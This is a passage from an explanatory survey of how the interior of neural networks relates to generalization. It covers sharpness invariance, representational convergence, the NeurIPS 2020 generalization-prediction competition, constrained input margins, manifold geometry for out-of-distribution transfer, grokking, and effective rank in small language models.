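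| Weight decay only | 98,000 |
| Compression penalty only | 11,000 |
| Both | 8,000 |

With the compression penalty alone, two of the eight runs never reached 99%. Sheppard and colleagues count only the transformer's steps, not the extra computation for the second network. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights also sped up learning, so any pressure to use few dimensions may produce part of the benefit. Still, deliberately changing the interior affected how soon the network generalized.

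### Sharpness has the same ambiguity

Shifting scale between layers also affects measurements that ignore representations. ReLU networks allow fewer such changes than linear ones, because their Q can only reorder neurons or multiply them by positive numbers. The Q in the two-neuron example is allowed in both kinds of network.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues challenge the idea that flat solutions generalize better. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next layer by it leaves the outputs unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make any minimum with nonzero curvature as sharp as we like. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, but that volume is infinite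 for every minimum with nonzero layers, so all of these minima count as equally flat.

The following values are for the linear version of the two-neuron example, with half the summed squared error as the loss.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 2 | 200 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 200.02 |
| Product of the layers' largest singular values | 1 | 100 |
| Sharpness adjusted for weight size | 2 | 2 |
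| Path norm | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Function norm | 1 | 1 |

Adjusted sharpness moves each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. The function norm measures the size of the output scores after subtracting each input's average score.

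Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, point out that of the measures they study, only the function norm is unaffected by every change that preserves the outputs. The product of singular values stays the same when such a change rescales a whole layer, but not when it rescales the layer's neurons by different amounts, as here.

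*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes flatness invariant to layer rescaling by multiplying it by the squared size of the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines sharpness using the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the weights changes the network's predictions. This sharpness is invariant in theory, but the estimate used in practice still changes when the layers are rescaled.

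Invariance removes one source of error but does not by itself make a measure informative. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for a correlation with generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues' weak results with adjusted sharpness are consistent with that claim.

Despite the objection, unadjusted measures may still be useful on real networks, because training may avoid the extreme rescalings. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the stability limit of 20 would keep gradient descent from settling at the second solution in the table. Cheng and colleagues find that the plain size of the weights can still help explain generalization among networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay.

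### Do separately trained models converge?

In neural collapse, the clearest case of convergence, very different image networks arrive at the same symmetric arrangement of classes, but only in the last layer and only on the training images.

Whether behaviour determines the earlier layers depends on which differences between them we ignore. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) argues that similarity is relative to what an observer can do with a representation. In the two-neuron example, a linear regression can convert either hidden layer exactly into the other, so it would rate them as identical, but a comparison of their similarity matrices would not.

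Stitching tests what a network can do with another network's representation. Researchers attach the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, using a small trained connector. Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching must work in both directions before we can call the representations equivalent for a task. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the connector, but the reverse fails if the layer has discarded something the task needs.

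Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two representations with the same information about the input have the same information about every task that depends only on the input. But two representations can have the same information about one task and different information about the input. For example, two networks could both tell cats from trucks while only one retained the colour of the fur. The proof doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues' finding that the same representation can serve different functions, because it concerns what an ideal final layer could extract, while their finding concerns what the actual one computes.

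Two networks can have similar hidden layers and still compute different functions, so a high similarity score can mislead. When Braun and colleagues moved at random among solutions that compute the same function, a task-agnostic hidden layer could predict the hidden layers of networks that computed a different one. Correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated even when the function stayed fixed, unless both networks were task-specific. Braun and colleagues also cite work in which it was difficult to match networks of the same design trained from different random initial weights.

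Christensen and colleagues offer evidence of a looser convergence. Their edits worked in two transformers, a hybrid model and a recurrent one, so models with quite different designs separated a program's function from its language. Pythia, an older model trained on little code, did not pass the tests. The successful models are therefore organized similarly for these tasks, but their representations may not match number for number.

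A stronger idea is the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models approach a shared representation of the world as they improve. Kumar and colleagues cite it as an example of the optimism they question. Convergence alone wouldn't resolve their concern, since separately trained models could share a fractured representation. Two models can behave alike without having similar representations, but Braun and colleagues' theory suggests that models should arrive at similar ones if they learn from the same data under a similar pressure towards small weights, which might be why models would converge.

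## Predicting test performance from inside and outside

If networks that do equally well on their training data can differ inside, measuring the interior might show which of them will do well on new data. A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 tested this idea on 550 image classifiers (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers asked teams to submit programs that take a trained network and its training images and return one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. The programs had no access to test images.

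The networks were divided into eight groups, called tasks, each with one basic design and one set of images. Within a task, the networks differed in settings such as depth, width, batch size and weight decay. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports that the organisers trained every network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, so the networks could not be distinguished by training error. Their test accuracy still varied widely, ranging from 67% to 86% in one task that used CIFAR-10. Teams developed their measures on four of the tasks, and the organisers ranked them on the other four.

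### How the competition scored a measure

The score is based on pairs of networks. One network in each pair has the larger gap, and the measure is useful if its value helps to tell which. Mutual information expresses how much it helps. If the measure puts a share q of the pairs in the right order, the information, as a percentage of the maximum, is

100 × [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

| Pairs in the right order | Score |
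|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 70% | 12 |
| 80% | 28 |
| 90% | 53 |
| 100% | 100 |

A measure that put every pair in the wrong order would also score 100, because it would be just as informative.

A high score over all pairs of networks could still be misleading. If weight decay shrank both the weights and the generalization gap, the size of the weights would predict the gap even if the two had no other connection. The organisers therefore compared networks only within groups that shared certain settings, such as weight decay and depth. They repeated this for different combinations of settings and kept the lowest result.

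Jiang and colleagues took this procedure from a method for discovering causes, to test whether a measure is causally informative. It rules out many spurious correlations, but it controls for only a few settings at a time, and only those the organisers varied. Nobody changed the measured property while holding the rest of the network fixed. A high score is therefore still a correlation, although a more convincing one than usual.

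### Clusters and blended images

The winners were Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their measure multiplies two numbers, and only one of them comes from the interior. This is the Davies-Bouldin index, which describes how tightly a layer clusters the classes:

(1/K) Σ_i max_j (s_i + s_j) / d_ij

Here K is the number of classes, s_i is the typical distance of class i's representations from their mean, and d_ij is the distance between the means of classes i and j. For two classes with the values {0, 2} and {4, 6}, each s is 1 and d is 4, so the index is 0.5. Like separation fuzziness, it is lower when the classes are better separated. Natekar and Sharma averaged over the other classes instead of taking the maximum, because this gave better results on most tasks.

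The other number is exterior because it is computed only from the network's inputs and outputs. Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network misclassified the blend. A network that has memorized a mislabelled image will probably misclassify blends that include it.

The table compares the winning measure with others that Natekar and Sharma tried. They had limited access to the held-out tasks, so most measures have scores only for the two practice tasks.

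| Measure | CIFAR-10 practice task | SVHN practice task | Average of the four held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering × blended-image errors (winner) | 0.00 | 32.05 | 22.92 |
| Clustering alone | 1.76 | 7.98 | |
| Blended-image errors alone | 0.00 | 22.75 | |
| Hidden margins | 1.87 | 39.95 | |
| Hidden margins on blended images | 1.11 | 47.33 | 13.93 |
| Product of the layers' largest singular values, relative to the margin | 1.54 | 5.13 | |
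| Product of the layers' weight norms, relative to the margin | 2.84 | 4.92 | |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 | |
| VC dimension | 0.00 | 0.00 | |

(SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. A hidden margin is the distance from an image's representation to the nearest point in that layer's space where the network would change its answer.)

A score of 23 corresponds to putting about 77% of pairs in the right order, which is well above chance, but the winning measure was useless on the CIFAR-10 practice task. On SVHN, the exterior half alone did better than the interior half alone, so the result does not clearly favor interior analysis.

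The clustering scores depended heavily on the choice of layer. The scores in the table come from the first layer, which Natekar and Sharma considered the safest choice when networks have different designs. When they used the third layer from the end, the CIFAR-10 score rose from 1.76 to 25.22 and the SVHN score from 7.98 to 22.19. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which layer to use can't count on getting the higher scores.

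Scores on the development tasks predicted the final ranking poorly. On the two tasks that decided the provisional ranking, hidden margins on blended images scored an average of 38.9 and the eventual winner 23.9, but the winner scored higher on the held-out tasks. Mouton reports that the runner-up, which measured how well networks handle altered training images, scored 76% lower on the held-out tasks. So even among small image classifiers, measures that worked for some designs and data sets often failed for others.

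Mouton also describes a later, more exterior method, which uses an image generator to produce an artificial test set and then measures each network's accuracy on it. Its average of 50.9 on the development tasks is the highest that Mouton lists, but its developers could not adapt the generator to two of the held-out tasks, which had too few images. The method can predict test accuracy without identifying any property of the network that explains that accuracy.

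### Margins measured at the input

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that a measurement that skips the hidden layers can beat hidden margins. The input margin of an image is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that makes the network undecided between two classes. (The margins in the implicit-bias theorems for deep networks are instead output scores adjusted for the size of the weights.) If f_i is the score of the correct class and f_j the score of another, the distance is approximately

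(f_i − f_j) / ‖∇f_i − ∇f_j‖

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels. The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes.

Ordinary input margins predict test accuracy poorly. Mouton and colleagues suggest that this is because the smallest change that alters a network's prediction usually produces an image unlike any real one. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. A network may be very sensitive to those pixels, but this doesn't lower its test accuracy if they are black in the test images too.

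They therefore allowed changes only along the directions in which the training images vary most. If P is a matrix whose rows are the first few principal directions, the constrained margin is approximately

(f_i − f_j) / ‖P(∇f_i − ∇f_j)‖

Suppose images have two coordinates and vary almost entirely along the first. Two networks give the correct class a lead of 2, but the lead changes at different rates along the two coordinates.

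| | Change in lead along coordinate 1 | Along coordinate 2 | Ordinary margin | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Network B | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

By the ordinary margin, network B looks safer. The constrained margin ignores the second coordinate and reverses the order.

The formula treats the scores as if they changed at a constant rate, so Mouton and colleagues applied it repeatedly. They moved the image a quarter of the calculated distance towards the boundary, recalculated, and stopped when the distance settled. They averaged the final distances over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, which took one or two minutes per network. They chose the number of directions using a standard rule for finding where the variation levels off, which gave between 3 and 8, depending on the data set.

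The next table gives the rank correlation between the average margin and test accuracy in each task. The correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.66 means that 83% of pairs are in the right order.

| Network | Images | Constrained input margin | Ordinary input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Hidden margin, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
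| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Network in Network | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Fully convolutional, with batch normalization | CINIC-10 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Fully convolutional, without it | CINIC-10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Network in Network | Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Network in Network | Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
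| Network in Network | CIFAR-10, with altered copies | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

(Network in Network is a convolutional design, and CINIC-10 is a larger relative of CIFAR-10.)

Constrained margins beat hidden margins in six of the eight tasks. Under the competition's scoring, constrained margins averaged 27.0 on the held-out tasks, compared with 22.9 for the winner. Mouton and colleagues did not use those tasks to develop the method, which makes the comparison fairer. The best single hidden layer was the first, closest to the input, so these results don't suggest that a margin must be measured deep inside the network.

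Constrained margins are hard to compare between networks of different depths. In the first CIFAR-10 task, margin was clearly related to accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups, so a shallow network and a deep one with the same margin could have quite different accuracy. The measure also did poorly on the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalization, and no single setting explained why.

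It is unclear whether larger margins cause better performance. Mouton and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained networks to have larger input and hidden margins. The margins grew, but test accuracy did not improve significantly. That experiment used ordinary margins, so constrained ones might behave differently. In the competition, no network with a large constrained margin had low test accuracy, and Mouton and colleagues think that a larger constrained margin may always help. Testing this would require training networks to have larger constrained margins.

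### Measures that change when test error does not

A cause of good performance should change when performance changes and stay roughly constant otherwise. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that many measures calculated from a network's final weights do not meet this condition. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of 100 images up to the full dataset, and recorded the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network.

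With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000. These changes in training hardly affected the test error.

The path norm also keeps changing after the network has fitted every training image, falling slowly under gradient descent but rising about a hundredfold under Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that continued training increases the size of the scores without changing many answers. They also prove that, for networks whose outputs don't depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step but weights of very different sizes.

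Some measures are steadier but miss important differences. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn. A bound based on how often random weights produce a function that fits the training data ranked the three datasets correctly and also tracked how quickly test error fell with more data. But that bound does not depend on how the network was trained, so it can't be used to choose between two optimisers. It also can't account for any benefit from the features that a network learns.

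### New classes of image

The competition tested networks on new images from the same source as the training images. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found that the geometry of the last hidden layer can predict performance on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source, better than test accuracy can.

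A network's representations of each class form a cloud of points, called an object manifold. Projecting the clouds onto randomly chosen spaces with fewer and fewer dimensions tests how well they are separated. The critical dimension, N, is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time. Manifold capacity is the number of clouds divided by N, so a high capacity means the clouds are easy to separate.

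The critical dimension depends on three properties of the clouds:

N = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)]

where P is the number of clouds. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads out, giving more weight to the points that determine where a boundary can go. The effective radius R is the size of that spread relative to the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and it falls when the clouds shrink in ways that don't make them easier to separate. With two clouds, R = 1, Ψ = 0.9 and D = 9, N is 10 and the capacity is 0.2. Halving D to 4.5 doubles the capacity to 0.4.

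A low effective dimension therefore makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues found that a low dimension also tends to go with worse performance on classes that were not in the network's training data.

The researchers trained ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay. For each combination of network and optimiser, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks reached over 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. To see how useful the representations were for other classes, they trained a linear probe on each network's last hidden layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In two further settings, they used ImageNet pictures instead.

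Chou and colleagues calculated 18 measures from CIFAR-10 images alone and correlated each with the probe's accuracy on the new classes. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations they report over 16 settings for measurements on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Measure on the original classes | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |
| Spread within classes relative to class means (the neural collapse measure) | −0.50 | 0.89 |
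| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The participation ratio and the numerical rank also count the directions in which a class varies, but they don't account for which points matter for a boundary. Effective dimension was the most consistent measure. Test accuracy could be misleading, since among VGG-19 networks trained with gradient descent, those that did better on CIFAR-10 did much worse on the new classes.

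This doesn't contradict the competition, where tighter clusters were supposed to be a good sign, because the competition tested networks only on the classes they had learned. The experiments on neural collapse and transfer also found that tight clusters can be a disadvantage when the classes change.

### A test on published models

Chou and colleagues then tried the measure on 20 image networks from PyTorch, a software library. Each network has an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other collections of images, such as flowers, cars and aircraft. They made no prediction if the differences were too small or the two measures disagreed.

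The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Across all 20 networks, ImageNet accuracy correctly predicted the better weights only 37% of the time. But for 13 of the 14 networks in the 126 comparisons, the geometric measures predicted that the older weights would be better. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The measurements therefore added less than the comparison with ImageNet accuracy suggests.

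The newer weights come from training recipes that changed the data and the regularization. These changes might lower both the effective dimension and the performance on other images without one causing the other. Chou and colleagues list interventions on the geometry as future work.

The method was right on only one of the nine collections for the largest vision transformer, and on four for the next largest. It also didn't work on another kind of out-of-distribution data, in which the classes stay the same but the images are blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor there, although it didn't always work. Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but generalize poorly, so a higher value suggests better generalization only among trained networks of similar accuracy.

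The result also does not depend on the theory behind effective dimension. Other measures of the last layer, alone or in pairs, were right between 62% and 76% of the time on the published models. This makes it more likely that the geometry contains useful information, but harder to tell which property matters.

### Two speeds of learning in grokking

Measuring a network's interior during training can also reveal progress that doesn't show up in test accuracy. In grokking, test accuracy rises sharply only long after the network has fitted its training examples. One explanation is that the network starts in the lazy regime, where its representations are nearly fixed, and only later moves to the rich regime, where they change.

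Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this by dividing the network into two parts:

f(x) = Wφ(x)

Here φ(x) is the last hidden layer's representation of the input, and W is the final weight matrix, called the readout. If the representation barely changed until test accuracy rose, its critical dimension should also barely change until then.

The networks learned three tasks: adding two numbers modulo 113, combining two rearrangements of five objects, and finding the sign of the product of three inputs hidden among 40, each of which is 1 or −1. In every combination of task and architecture, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy rose, so the representation was already improving. By the time test accuracy rose, between about 20% and 80% of the total fall on training examples had happened, and between 5% and 50% of the fall on test examples.

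Chou and colleagues argue that the readout learns faster than the representation, so it adapts to the training examples before the representation is good enough for new ones. As evidence, they compare the last layer's neural tangent kernel with a table showing which examples share a label. Before grokking, the match was much closer for training examples than for test examples, and the difference then shrank towards zero. The difference was much smaller in similar networks that did not grok.

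This evidence separates the representation from the readout less cleanly than the formula does. For a linear readout, the kernel is the dot product of two representations, φ(x)·φ(x′), which doesn't include the readout weights W. A difference in the kernel between training and test examples therefore shows that the network represents them differently. That difference may well push the readout towards memorization, but it doesn't measure the readout directly.

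Fitting a linear probe, here with a penalty on large weights, is closer to a causal test than a correlation is, because it changes only the readout. If the probe does much better than the network's own readout, that readout was part of the problem.

Chou and colleagues used it to examine an earlier example of grokking on MNIST, in which the starting weights were multiplied by more than four and the network trained on only 1,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension grew, so the representation was getting worse. With ordinary starting weights and more data, both the delay and this decline disappeared. Delayed generalization can therefore have different causes in different networks, even when the accuracy curves look alike.

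Chou and colleagues also studied double descent over training time instead of model size. When some labels are wrong, test accuracy can rise, fall and then recover as training continues. Throughout the experiment, a probe fitted to the correct labels did better than the network's own readout. While test accuracy was falling, the probe stopped improving and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was deteriorating too. During the recovery, the kernel matched the wrong labels more closely than the correct ones. They conclude that the wrong labels had come to dominate the readout's learning. This does not explain why test accuracy recovered.

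Removing the incorrect labels eliminated both the dip and the warning signs. This shows that label noise caused the pattern, but not whether the damage to the representation or the poor readout mattered more, since the noise affected both. The explanation of the peak in linear regression doesn't change, since the features there are fixed and only the readout can learn. In a deep network, a similar curve can also involve changes in the representation.

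The evidence covers only the last hidden layer of small networks, trained mostly on artificial tasks. Both MLPs and transformers showed the slow improvement before grokking. In MLPs, the class centres became more aligned with one another and the directions of variation within classes became less aligned, but in transformers the opposite happened. A measure based on either kind of alignment would therefore need a different interpretation for each architecture.

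### Geometry and loss in language models

Most of these measures don't transfer directly to language models. Constrained margins and blended images rely on small changes to pixels, but there is no text halfway between "cat" and "truck". Measures of class geometry need a manageable number of classes, while a language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens. The competition's networks also fitted their training images almost perfectly, whereas most language models don't fit their training text that closely.

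Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested a measure that any language model allows. They trained 108 small transformers with between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, on between 8 and 128 billion tokens. They also varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay. For each model they calculated the effective rank of the matrix that turns the last representation into token scores. If the singular values of the matrix are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and p_k is the share of σ_k in their total, the effective rank is

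exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, the maximum. Values of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.2, or 55% of the maximum. Earlier studies had linked a low effective rank to poor performance, but almost all of their evidence came from the Pythia family of models.

Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but with many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum. The exterior measure, loss on text like the training data, was a better predictor of loss on other kinds of text, such as computer code, and the relationship was nearly linear. It had an advantage, though, because it was the same quantity the researchers wanted to predict, measured on different text.

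Neither measure reliably predicted how well a model would do after further training on Python code. Effective rank, the interior measure, was more useful for predicting the damage from quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Some of the smallest models became much worse when quantized. Their very low effective rank was a sign of this weakness, even though their loss before quantization was good.

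Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether a low effective rank causes the rise in loss seen late in training in small Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose just as the effective rank dropped sharply. Neither change occurred in a model they trained with the same configuration except for the order in which each layer applies attention and the MLP. When they trained this model with less data and smaller batches, its effective rank fell gradually to a low level but its loss did not rise, so a low rank is not enough to cause the rise in loss.

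Training settings explain much of the original correlation. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, sometimes without lowering the loss. Weaker weight decay reduced the rank, with mixed effects on the loss. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the geometry mainly reflects how a model was trained, and recommend comparing it only between models trained with matching settings.

The geometry of the representations might still be more useful than that of the matrix. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports that the spread of a model's hidden representations can predict perplexity and accuracy on later tasks without labelled data. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that the last layer's representations changed little between training settings and did not account for differences in performance. Their models were far smaller than current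 language models, so their results don't rule out a useful interior measure at larger scales.
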